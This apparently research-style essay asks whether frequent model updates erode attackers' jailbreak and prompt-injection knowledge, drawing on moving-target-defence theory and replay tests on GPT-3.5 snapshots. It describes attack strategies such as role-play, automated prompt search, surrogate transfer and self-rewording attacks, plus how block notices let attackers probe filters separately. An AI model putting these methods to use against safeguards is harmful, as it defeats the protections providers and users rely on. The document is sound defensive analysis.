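# Does frequent model turnover weaken what attackers have learned about deployed language models?

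## What a model update changes and what attackers know

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to written requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run these models on their own machines and sell access to them. They train the models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help breaking into computer systems, and add filters to catch what the training misses. Some people try to get the forbidden help anyway and keep notes on what works.

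Companies replace their models every few weeks or months, mostly to improve performance and lower prices. Each replacement might make some of what attackers have learned out of date. If it reliably does, then model turnover (replacing or retraining the model behind a service) protects the service without anyone having planned it. When security engineers repeatedly change a system to get this protection, they call it moving-target defence.

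Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it withdrew the model and began redirecting all requests for it to its successor, 3.8 Flash. An attacker who had spent those eight weeks collecting prompts that got forbidden answers out of 3.7 Flash could still send them to the same address, but a different model would answer. The effect on the attacker depends on how many of the prompts still work and how long it takes to replace the ones that don't. A provider can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

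### Jailbreaks, injections and what counts as success

The prompts in that file are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in an American non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, also uses the word for tampering with the model itself. Only someone with a copy of the model can do that, so for a hosted service only the prompts matter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. An attacker loses far more when an update blocks a universal jailbreak than when it blocks a narrow one.

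In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user or operator. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection and traces it to a basic feature of these systems, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. A model can therefore follow instructions in text that was only meant to inform it. Turnover probably affects this attack and jailbreaking differently. A jailbreaker usually sees the answer and can try again at once, but someone who plants text on a web page may never learn which model read it, and so has reason to write text that works on many versions from the start.

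An attack transfers when it was made against one model and also works on another. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, put this formally. A prompt *p* transfers from an original model *f*_orig to a new model *f*_new if and only if

*c*(*f*_orig(*p*)) ∧ *c*(*f*_new(*p*)),

where *c* is a test that comes out true when a response counts as harmful, and ∧ means "and". Put the old and new versions of one service in place of the two models, and the question about the attacker's file becomes a question about transfer.

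Everything then depends on *c*. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed under a stated criterion. Because they have thousands of responses to grade, they usually have a judge model do it. A laxer measure is the non-refusal rate, the share of attacks that the model does not refuse, even if its answer is harmless. The two rates can differ widely. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked four generations of Gemma, Google's family of freely downloadable models. Gemma 3 failed to refuse 68.7% of the attacks, but the judge found a harmful answer in only 33.7%. When a larger judge model re-graded 46 answers from the study that the first judge had called harmful, it agreed on 34.

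Companies and attackers also disagree publicly about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with prompts shortly after Anthropic launched it in June 2026, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Because of this disagreement, any claim that an update "fixed" a jailbreak is also ambiguous.

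### Five kinds of turnover

The smallest kind of turnover is a safety update to a model with essentially the same weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The provider may adjust the weights slightly with extra safety training, or leave them alone and change the safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. Anthropic did the latter in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms on ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure does not cover variations on the reported technique.

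A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model that customers can call by name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which OpenAI plans to switch off on 11 December 2026. Other names refer to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that chat-latest, the name for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, moved to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Customers and attackers who use that name get the new model without changing their code. A model's behaviour can also change after a repair that leaves its name the same. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models took in images, kept the names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

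A provider may change the architecture, training data and safety training together in a new generation. Gemma 2 handled only text, for instance, while Gemma 3 could also take in images. Outsiders often find it hard to tell a new generation from a retrained old one. Version numbers are a poor guide because a provider can give a new number to a minor or a major revision.

A change of provider replaces all of that, along with the surrounding filters and account rules. Such changes are ordinary for services that resell other companies' models. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and several of Anthropic's Claude models on 1 September. It suggested a successor from the same company for each, but a customer who has to switch models anyway may well choose a rival's.

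Random switching between requests differs from the rest because the operator retires no models. It keeps several running and picks one at random for each request, so the attacker cannot know which model will read the next prompt. Some services already switch models by rule, which is a weaker defense. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests on certain sensitive topics, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An attacker can learn this rule because the topic of the request triggers the switch and Anthropic notifies the user when it blocks a request.

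### The pace of releases in late 2026

New versions now arrive weeks apart. The dates below come from Google's and OpenAI's release notes and from Anthropic's announcements, the latest of which is *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The date of the GPT-6.2 launch comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

| Line of models | Recent releases, 2026 | Days between them |
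|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Flash | 3.5 (19 May), 3.6 (21 July), 3.7 (13 August), 3.8 (2 September) | 63, 23, 20 |
| OpenAI, GPT Sol | 5.6 (9 July), 6 (22 September), 6.1 (29 September), 6.2 (17 November) | 75, 7, 49 |
| OpenAI, chat-latest | 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October | 27, 43, 62 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable | 5 (9 June), 5.2 (9 November), with 5.1 in between | 153 in all |

A new release doesn't immediately replace the old version, which commonly stays available for months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists Fable 5 and 5.1 as active beside 5.2. Google's automatic routing is more disruptive because it removes the old target, and Google is about to do it again with a top model. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, and from 15 December, nine weeks later, all requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot,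 a site that republishes such notices.

Models can also change just before release. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI believes some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 missed last-minute improvements. The same launch brought stricter safeguards against misuse for hacking, so customers got a new model and new filters on the same day. If an old attack fails on GPT-6.2, an outsider cannot tell from the failure alone whether the model or the filters stopped it.

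### What the attacker knows

Of everything an attacker has, saved prompts go out of date fastest. An update can make a prompt fail just by changing how the model responds to its exact wording, and retraining can do this by accident. In Mitra's study, attacks made for one Gemma generation and sent unchanged to another drew harmful answers between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time.

Attackers' prompts draw on general strategies, such as wrapping a request in fiction, asking the model to play a role, disguising the text, or starting with something innocent and escalating over several turns. MITRE publishes a list of nine common ones. A strategy is much harder to block than a single prompt, because the model has to recognise the forbidden request in wordings that its trainers never saw. Some evidence suggests that ordinary updates don't achieve this. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated attack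 tool, notes that attacks found for Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 after minimal adaptation, though this is the researchers' impression and they did not measure the rate.

Attackers can also automate the search for prompts that work. A program writes candidate prompts, sends them to the target model, scores the replies and builds on the best. This procedure isn't specific to any model version, so an update defeats it only if the new model leaves few working prompts to find, or if the provider cuts off feedback by limiting queries or closing the accounts that send them. Mitra's search took about four hours per run on downloaded models, where there was no account to close, so a search against a commercial service would probably take at least that long.

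A surrogate model is a model the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker can develop an attack on the surrogate with unlimited tries and send the target only the finished version. The target's provider can't update the surrogate. It can only make its own model differ enough that attacks stop transferring, and models from different companies have often been too similar to prevent this. Cai and colleagues recount that in 2023, prompts made on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Those models have since been replaced, but attacks have also transferred to a newer one. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that of 40 attacks developed on one open model and sent unchanged to OpenAI's GPT-5, 28 succeeded under a looser criterion and 7 under a stricter one. This seems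 at odds with Mitra's low figures, but the two studies used different attacks, models and judges, and attacks picked for their success on the surrogate should be expected to transfer better than an archive that includes many failures.

Finally, an attacker learns about the system around the model, including where its filter sits and how cautious that filter is. Cai and colleagues distinguish guards that read only the prompt from guards that also read the answer. They found that LlamaGuard 2, a widely used filter, caught only 71.6% of one automated method's prompts when it read the prompt alone. Anthropic trains its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and can widen or narrow that margin. What an attacker knows about the filter stays accurate when the main model is retrained, but a change to the classifier can immediately make it obsolete.

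OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all check accounts before giving customers access to their more permissive models. OpenAI has separate approval tiers for security work, Anthropic verifies organisations that want Claude Mythos (the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards), and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon for defenders on an allowlist. An attacker who has found a way to get approved keeps that advantage through any number of new models, until the provider changes its admission rules or removes the account.

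### Weakening as cost

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, but says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks very resource-intensive to produce. Turnover should be judged the same way: an update weakens attackers' knowledge to the extent that it increases the time or money they need to recover what they had before. An update that breaks half of an attacker's prompts and leaves no known way to replace them may do more than one that breaks every prompt but lets the attacker replace them in an afternoon.

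Two kinds of experiment can test how much an update sets attackers back. In a replay test, researchers send the attacks made for the old version, unchanged, to the new one and see how many still work. In a fresh attack, they run the same attack-finding method from the start on the new version. This shows what a persistent attacker can achieve there and, if the researchers record the hours and queries, how much effort it takes. Most real attackers probably work somewhere in between, editing the attacks they already have.

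The two tests can give opposite results, because a new model can resist most old attacks and still be easier to break with fresh ones than its predecessor was. When Mitra replayed other generations' attacks on Gemma 3, between 4.5% and 6.7% succeeded. The fresh attack on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the same method on Gemma 2.

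## What changing the target can achieve in theory

Security engineers were changing their systems to confuse attackers long before they had language models to protect. The most widespread example is address-space randomisation, which Windows, macOS and Linux all use. Many attacks on ordinary software make a program jump to code at a known place in the computer's memory. If the operating system shuffles the memory layout whenever a program starts, an attack written for one layout will usually crash the program. But an attacker can still work out the new layout by trial and error, so some engineers proposed reshuffling it repeatedly while the program runs.

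Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) concluded in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that, for several kinds of attack, reshuffling adds little or no protection beyond the first shuffle.

### A service with a secret key

In their model, a defender runs a service, *S*, with a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. The defender picks a secret key *k* at random and runs a transformed version of the service, *S*_k. Legitimate users should notice no difference, so *S*_k(*x*) ≈ *S*(*x*) for every legitimate input *x*. But an attack *a* that would take over *S* does no harm to *S*_k. The flaw is still there, and an attacker who learns *k* can build an adjusted attack, *a*_k, that takes over *S*_k. In address-space randomisation, for example, *k* is the random distance by which the operating system has moved the program's code.

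The attacker first probes the service for information about the key, then constructs and launches an attack. If the defender switches to a new key before the attack finishes, the attack fails and the attacker has to start again, knowing nothing about the new key. Evans and colleagues sort attacks into five classes by how they use the key, which determines how much re-keying hinders them.

### Attacks that don't depend on the key

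A circumvention attack exploits something that the transformation leaves unchanged, so re-keying does not help the defender, however often it happens. Shuffling a web server's memory, for example, does not stop an attacker who slips commands into a database query, because that flaw lies in the application's logic. Sometimes the defender transforms only part of the system. One version of Mac OS X shuffled its shared libraries but not the program's own code, so attackers could target that code.

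*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) argues that a defence either has coverage or doesn't. To have it, the parts that stay still must not be enough for an attack by themselves, and they must reveal nothing about the parts that move. Moving 80% of a system may therefore be no safer than moving half of it, if neither moves the part that the attacker needs.

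In a deputy attack, the attacker gets the program to apply the key for them. Many transformed programs must contain both the key and the code that uses it to run. An attacker who can steer that code doesn't need to learn the key. Changing the key makes no difference, because the code applies whichever key is current. Evans and colleagues find no advantage in re-keying against this class either.

### Guessing the whole key

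A brute-force attacker tries one key after another and learns only whether each guess was right. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely keys. If the key stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess, and the chance of finding the key on exactly the *t*-th try is

(999/1000) × (998/999) × … × 1/(1001 − *t*) = 1/1000.

Each position from first to last is equally likely, so the average is (1 + 2 + … + 1,000)/1,000, or about 500 tries.

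If the defender picks a new key after every try, crossing off wrong guesses no longer helps, because the new key may be one that the attacker has already tried. Each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average. Doubling the attacker's work in this way is the most that re-keying can do, because changing the key more than once between tries adds nothing. The attacker is also no longer guaranteed to succeed. A fixed key is always found within 1,000 tries, but if the key changes after every try, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 tries fail.

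Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, proved this result and showed how little the doubling matters in practice. They added a known type of flaw to a copy of the Apache web server and then attacked the server. The operating system could put the code they needed in any of 65,536 places, so they expected to find it in 32,768 tries on average. Over ten runs, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. Changing the layout after each try would have raised the expected number of tries to 65,536, which would still take only minutes.

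Enlarging the set of possible keys protects much more than changing the key often. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key, so one additional bit gives as much protection as the fastest possible re-keying. Shacham and colleagues expected this kind of guessing to be infeasible on newer computers, which have at least 40 bits to randomise.

Attackers can also shrink the search by building attacks that work for many keys at once, which Evans and colleagues call entropy reduction. In one old technique, the attacker puts many filler instructions in front of the malicious code, so that a jump to any of them leads to that code. With 127 bytes of filler, a single guess covers up to 128 locations. If each guess in the example above covered 10 of the 1,000 keys, the attacker would need about 50 tries against a fixed key and 100 against one that kept changing. Changing the key would still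 double the number of tries, but the attacker would need only a tenth as many in either case.

### Learning the key piece by piece

Some flaws leak information about the key. For example, a program might return part of its own memory in an error message and so reveal where everything is. The attacker can then write an attack that fits. Re-keying defeats this attack if the new key arrives after the leak and before the attack, a condition Hobson and colleagues call timeliness. Shacham and colleagues accept that frequent changes limit the damage from leaks. But attackers can automate writing the attack, so the gap is often only as long as it takes for two messages to go back and forth over the network. Hobson and colleagues consider the lack of timeliness the greatest flaw in existing moving-target defences. Designers often change the system on a timer without considering whether its timing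 is related to what the attacker is doing.

Re-keying can help most against incremental attacks, in which the attacker needs many successful probes and each one reveals only a fragment of the key. Evans and colleagues give the example of a key made of four fragments, each with 256 possible values. The attacker can tell when a single fragment is right, so finding one takes 128.5 probes on average and finding all four takes 514, with a maximum of 1,024. An attacker who had to guess the whole key at once would face 256⁴ possibilities, or about 4.3 billion.

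If the defender changes the key after every 100 probes, the attacker must find all four fragments within one round of 100 or start again. There are C(100, 4) = 3,921,225 possibilities for which four probes hit their fragments in a successful round. Dividing by the 256⁴ possible keys gives a chance of about 0.09% per round. The attacker will need around 1,100 rounds, or 110,000 probes, which is more than 200 times as many as for a fixed key.

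For longer rounds the count has to leave out cases in which one fragment would take more than 256 probes. With *b* fragments of *s* values each, the number of ways to finish on exactly the *L*-th probe is

*N*(*L*) = Σ (−1)^t C(*b*, *t*) C(*L* − *ts* − 1, *b* − 1), summed over *t* from 0 to *b*,

and the chance of finishing then is *N*(*L*)/*s*^b. The chapter prints the denominator with a stray 2 in front. It has to be *s*^b, the number of possible keys, because otherwise the chances don't add up to one. The chapter's own figure of 2³² keys for this example, which equals 256⁴, confirms it.

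The following table applies the formula to several intervals.

| New key after every | Chance of success per round | Average probes needed | Compared with a fixed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 33 million times |
| 50 probes | 0.005% | 930,000 | 1,800 times |
| 100 probes | 0.09% | 110,000 | 210 times |
| 200 probes | 1.5% | 13,000 | 26 times |
| 500 probes | 46% | 960 | 1.9 times |
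| 800 probes | 97% | 530 | 1.02 times |
| Never | | 514 | 1 |

The benefit disappears quickly once the interval between key changes is about as long as the attack. Changing the key every 500 probes only doubles the attacker's work, and changing it every 800 probes gains the defender about 2%.

Evans and colleagues judge re-keying more harshly than this table suggests. They call re-keying every 50 or 100 probes ineffective because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. With a new key every 100 probes, that takes about 250,000 probes, and how soon the attacker gets there depends on how fast they can send them. The attack on Apache made roughly 150 tries a second. At that speed, 110,000 probes take 12 minutes, while 514 take three seconds. That delay makes little difference to a server's owner, but the extra probes would matter a great deal to an attacker who pays for every query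 or loses the account after a few hundred suspicious ones.

### When a change is worth paying for

Changing a system also costs the defender, who usually has cheaper ways to deal with an attacker. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) models this choice as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource. The defender can "take" the resource, which wins back control but leaves the attacker with everything learned so far, much as when a company resets a compromised machine. The defender can also "morph" it, which costs more but wins back control, interrupts any attack under way and wipes out what the attacker has learned.

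In one of their examples, a take costs 1 unit and a morph costs 3, and an attacker who already knows the system needs 10 units of time on average to break in. If an attacker who starts from scratch needs 100 units of time, the defender does best to morph every 43 and never use a take. This is just enough to make attacking unprofitable, and the defender keeps 93% of the resource's value after costs. If starting from scratch takes only 20 units of time, the defender should never morph, because a take every 5.5 units of time deters the attacker at a lower cost. The defender then keeps 82% of the value.

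Jones and colleagues found that morphing added no value over a wide range of costs and attack speeds. Where it did help, the best policy usually switched from never morphing to morphing as often as possible. Whether morphing is worthwhile depends on its cost and the gap between an experienced attacker's speed and a beginner's. In the second example, morphing set the attacker back by 10 units, which was too little to justify the cost.

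### Rotating among different systems

So far the defender has changed the key but kept the same system, with the same flaw. A defender can also move a service among systems with different flaws, which is closer to a provider replacing one model with another. The results are less reassuring, because such changes can make things worse.

Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, moved an application among five operating systems. The attacker had working attacks on Fedora, CentOS and Gentoo, but Debian and FreeBSD resisted both attacks in the experiment. The defender didn't know which systems were weak.

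If this defender picks one system at random and stays there, the attacker's chance of winning is 3 in 5, or 60%. If the defender instead picks two at random and alternates between them, an attacker who needs only a moment of control wins if either is weak. Nine of the ten possible pairs include a weak system, so this attacker's chance rises to 90%. An attacker who must keep control through a switch wins only if both systems are weak, which is true of three pairs in ten, so that chance falls to 30%. Rotating among three systems raises the first attacker's chance to 100% and lowers the second's to 10%.

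In *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, Okhravi, Riordan and Carter tested a defense that moves an application between systems. On their testbed, the application spent 40 to 60 seconds on each system, and they ran 300 trials of 15 minutes for each number of systems. Adding systems often helped attackers who needed between 60 and 120 seconds of uninterrupted control, but it helped the defender when attackers needed more than 120 seconds. When the researchers also restored each system to a clean state while it was idle, attackers who needed more than 60 seconds never succeeded, because the application no longer moved onto machines they had already taken over.

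A formula from Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, shows how many systems a defender may need before rotation pays. They write the attacker's chance of success as

*a* = (1 − (1 − *e*)^o)(1 − *p*)^i,

where *e* is the chance that the attacker has a working attack on any one configuration, *o* is the number of configurations, *p* is the chance that the defender catches each break-in, and *i* is the number of break-ins the attacker needs. The first factor grows with *o*, since more configurations mean more chances that one is weak. The second shrinks, since the attacker has to break in again after each change, and *i* rises in proportion to *o*. Suppose *e* is 10%, *p* is 2% and *i* equals *o*. A single fixed configuration gives the attacker a chance of 9.8%. With 10 configurations this rises to 53%, and the defender needs about 115 of them just to get back to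 where a fixed system started.

The choice of systems matters as well as the number. Carter and colleagues measured how much code each pair of operating systems shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fedora and Gentoo scored 0.87, while FreeBSD scored below 0.04 with each of the others. In a simulation, they made one randomly chosen system weak and gave each of the others a chance of being weak equal to its similarity score. To succeed, the attacker had to stay in control for three intervals in a row. The attacker succeeded in 79% of trials when the defender switched at random, but in only 2% when the defender always moved to the system least like the recent ones. The improvement came from breaking up runs of weak systems, which were in use for almost as much of the time under the second policy (49%) as under the first (54%).

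Their best policy soon settles into a fixed rotation. This seems to contradict the common rule that a moving-target defence loses its advantages if its movements are predictable, because attackers will learn the schedule and plan around it (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*). The rule and the simulation assume different attackers. The simulated attacker already has a full set of attacks and launches them at every system at once, so knowing the schedule doesn't help. An attacker who still has to develop an attack for each system would benefit from knowing which system comes next.

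### One input against several variants

A different design runs several versions of a service at the same time and gives each one every input. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) build the versions so that no single input can compromise all of them. Their simplest example uses two copies of a program that have no valid memory addresses in common, so an attack that relies on a particular address must fail in at least one copy. A monitor compares the copies and, if they behave differently, stops them before any answer goes out.

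This removes the need for a secret. The attacker may know exactly how both copies work and still have no input that gets through, so guessing and probing don't help. Circumvention attacks remain possible, as they do against all of these defences. Deputy attacks also remain possible, because each copy contains its own code for undoing the transformation. The method also takes more computation, because it runs every request several times, and it only works if the copies behave identically on all legitimate inputs.

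The rule for combining the results strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. Okhravi and colleagues tested a version of their rotating system that ran on three operating systems at once and went by majority vote. Seven of the ten ways to choose three systems from their five include at least two weak ones, so an attacker who needed only brief control won 70% of the time, compared with 60% against a single system. If the attacker had needed to defeat all three at once, the attack would have succeeded with only one of the ten choices.

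### What carries over to language models

We can apply the key model to language models by treating their general willingness to follow instructions as the flaw, and whatever is specific to one version's weights as the key. Each of the five classes then roughly corresponds to a type of attack on deployed models.

| Class of attack | Gain from re-keying | Closest counterpart against a language model |
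|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | None | A strategy, such as role-play, that works on any version |
| Deputy | None | Getting the new model to adapt the attack to itself |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | At most doubles the effort | Sending many random variations, or prompts written to suit many versions |
| Probing | Some, if the change comes between probe and attack | Finding out what a filter lets through, then writing a prompt to match |
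| Incremental | Possibly large, if changes come faster than the attack | An automated search that improves a prompt step by step against one version |

Much of what attackers know seems to belong in the first row. Models of every generation are trained to continue fictional scenarios and answer follow-up questions, so a strategy that exploits these behaviors doesn't depend on the key. Prompt injection is an even clearer case, because a new model that still takes in instructions and data through one channel is also vulnerable. Attackers may need to change only the exact wording.

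Even the factor of two mostly disappears for brute-force attacks that send random variations of a prompt. The factor arises because an attacker with a fixed target can rule out wrong guesses, but random variations don't narrow the search in this way. If 2% of the variations succeed, the attacker needs 50 tries on average. An update that leaves the rate at 2% doesn't change that average, so updating helps the defender only if it lowers the rate.

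A prompt tuned to one version's weights does depend on the key, and the search that produces it resembles an incremental attack, since each step builds on what the last one revealed. In theory, changing the model could help a lot here, but only if models change faster than attackers can finish their search, and they don't appear to. Mitra's automated search took about four hours per run on downloaded models, and the shortest gap between the releases listed earlier was seven days, enough for 42 such runs. In the example with four fragments, this is like changing the key every 21,000 probes to stop an attack that needs 514. An attacker who repeats the search after every weekly release has no working prompt for four hours in 168, or about 2% of the time. Query limits on a commercial service could make the search much slower, and the comparison would change if it took weeks, so measured times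 to break a new version matter more here than the theory.

The attacker's goal also matters, as it did with the rotating operating systems. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer needs to succeed only once. A provider that keeps several old versions on sale alongside the new one gives this attacker more targets, and one weak version is enough. Someone who has hijacked a model during a long automated task needs to keep control, and a change of model partway through might end that control. But a provider that replaces its model every few weeks will rarely do so during a task that lasts hours.

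In the game's terms, a provider that closes an attacker's account makes a take, and one that brings in a new model makes something like a morph. Providers replace their models for commercial reasons anyway, so the protective effect may cost them almost nothing extra. It is therefore fair to count turnover as a small benefit, but this is a poor reason to speed it up, because each additional change would add its own cost and would be worth making only if it set attackers back a long way.

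Evans and colleagues suggest that frequent changes are more useful when two defences are combined so that the attacker has to break both together. If one has 2²⁴ possible keys and the other 2⁸, the attacker faces 2³² combinations, provided that a failed attempt doesn't show which defence stopped it. If it does, the attacker can break them one at a time and has to try at most 2²⁴ + 2⁸ keys. A model and its safeguard classifier form such a pair. Telling users when the classifier has blocked a request is fair to honest customers, but it also lets attackers work on the classifier and the model separately. Evans and colleagues also advise staggering the changes to the two defences, so that the attacker never has long with both unchanged. Providers could do this fairly easily with a model and its classifier.

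The N-variant design is harder to apply to language models. A provider could send each prompt to three models and release an answer only if none of them refused. If 20% of attacks worked on each model and the models' weaknesses were independent, 0.8% would get through. But nobody knows how to build language models whose weaknesses are guaranteed not to overlap, as Cox and colleagues could do with memory addresses. A strategy that works on all three models would get through as often as before. The monitor also couldn't rely on checking for identical output, because two models give different answers to most legitimate questions. Legitimate users would be refused whenever any of the three models refused. Defences that switch between machine-learning models have to deal with the same overlap in weaknesses.

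### Where the comparison breaks down

A new key completely replaces the old one, but an old model often remains available after a new one is released. An attacker who can still call the old version by name has lost nothing, and the release has only added a second target. A new model also behaves differently for everyone, so customers have to test it again, whereas changing a key doesn't affect legitimate use.

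The theory further assumes that each key is a fresh random draw. Hobson and colleagues express this as a condition on the moving part of the system, *D*. If *T* is the time an attack takes and the attacker has been watching up to time *t*₀, then

*I*(*D*_{t₀+T} ; *D*_τ) = 0 for every τ ≤ *t*₀.

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from knowing another. The condition is that everything the attacker has seen of the system's past reveals nothing about its state when the attack arrives. Successive language models are very unlikely to meet this condition, because a provider usually trains them on overlapping data with similar methods and sometimes makes one by adjusting another.

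If successive models were independent draws from a large set of keys, an old attack would almost never work on a new model. In the example with four fragments, its chance would be 1 in 4.3 billion. The transferred attacks in Mitra's study and in *ContextualJailbreak* succeeded far more often. Their success rates don't cleanly measure how much one model's weaknesses depend on another's, because some of the prompts probably worked through general strategies rather than details of the weights. Either way, attackers can reuse some of their old attacks. Carter and colleagues would have the defender switch to the system least likely to be vulnerable if the current one is. A provider that replaces a model with its direct successor is probably choosing one of the systems most likely to share its weaknesses.

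The last difference can favour the defender. Re-keying hides a flaw without repairing it, so it cannot prevent circumvention. A provider can retrain a model to refuse a whole family of attacks, including ones that would have worked under any key, and can keep that improvement in every later version. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was a narrow repair of this kind. The formulas above don't account for such repairs, or for changes that introduce new weaknesses, as seems to have happened between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

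## Testing old attacks on updated commercial models

In theory, an update should break prompts tuned to one version's weights and leave general strategies working. A replay test reruns an attacker's saved attacks on the updated model to measure how many still work. The clearest results come from 2023 and early 2024, when OpenAI kept several dated versions of GPT-3.5 available at once.

### How to run a replay test

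The tester needs two fixed snapshots of the model, because a name such as chat-latest can switch to a new model during the test. The tester then chooses a list of forbidden questions and the attacks to use with each, and sends exactly the same text to both snapshots. The judge model, its instructions and the target's randomness setting also have to stay the same, because a change in any of them could be mistaken for a change in the target.

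A tester also needs to rerun the old attacks on the old version, even if they have already worked there. Models answer with some randomness, so any archive of successful attacks includes some that worked by chance. If a tester tries 100 prompts that each work half the time and keeps the 50 that worked, only about 25 of those will work on the same model again. Without this rerun, an update that changed nothing would seem to have broken half the archive. The rerun has to happen while the old version is still available, because once OpenAI has switched off a snapshot, nobody outside the company can test it.

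Models sometimes answer forbidden questions without any attack, so the tester also sends the plain questions to both versions. If a share *a* of the questions get an answer under attack and a share *b* get one without, then

(*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

is the share of normally refused questions that the attack opens up. It is a net figure, because an attack can also spoil an answer that the plain question would have got. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI systems, builds on the same kind of pairing. Its "Resilience Gap" compares a model's safety under attack with its safety when people ask normally.

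Testers should give every attack method the same number of tries and ask the plain questions just as many times. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 independent tries, so comparing a single replay of an old prompt with a search that tries 25 new ones would favor the search.

Finally, the tester runs fresh attacks on both versions as well as replaying the old ones. If the replays fail on the new version but the fresh attacks succeed, the update has made the attacker's saved attacks out of date without making the model much harder to break. If both fail, the new version is probably more resistant, at least to that method. With 160 questions, a gap of up to about 11 percentage points between two versions could be due to chance, although comparing them question by question lowers that threshold somewhat.

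### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, came close to running this full test on the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred the model from answering, 30 in each of 13 categories. For the replay, Takemoto combined each question with 24 human-written jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from eight online communities, and counted the question as broken if at least one of the 24 got a direct answer. They broke 77.2% of the questions on the March version, 66.1% on the June version and 51.3% on the November version. With 390 questions, chance can't plausibly explain a fall of about 26 percentage points.

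The fresh attack was an automated deputy attack that has the target model itself reword a question in milder terms, with up to 25 tries per question. It succeeded on more than 80% of the questions with each of the three versions, including 81.0% with the November version, where successful attacks took 4.1 tries on average. When Takemoto had Google's Gemini-Pro do the rewording instead, the success rate against GPT-3.5 fell to 65.1%. Replays and fresh attacks took almost the same number of tries, but each fresh try required two requests to the target, one to reword the question and one to ask it.

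Takemoto also asked each of the 390 questions 25 times with no attack, and the November version answered 134 of them (34.4%) at least once. It answered 200 (51.3%) with the collected prompts and 316 with the fresh ones. Most of the 51.3% that seemed to survive two updates therefore did not depend on the attacks. The collected prompts gained a net 66 questions, or 26% of the 256 that the model otherwise refused, while the fresh prompts gained 182, or 71%.

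The size of the attacks' decline between March and November is less certain, because Takemoto gives the no-attack rate as a number only for November and shows the other two only on a plot. If the rate was 34.4% throughout, the net gain from the collected prompts shrank from 167 questions to 66. If the March version answered more plain questions than that, some of the decline came from OpenAI teaching the model to refuse plain questions, and the prompts themselves lost less of their effect.

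The averages also hide large differences between categories. These are some of the results for the November version.

| Category of question | No attack | Collected prompts | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal opinion | 86.7% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Health consultation | 43.3% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% | 10.0% | 76.7% |
| Illegal activity | 0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |
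| Fraud | 0% | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| All 13 categories | 34.4% | 51.3% | 81.0% |

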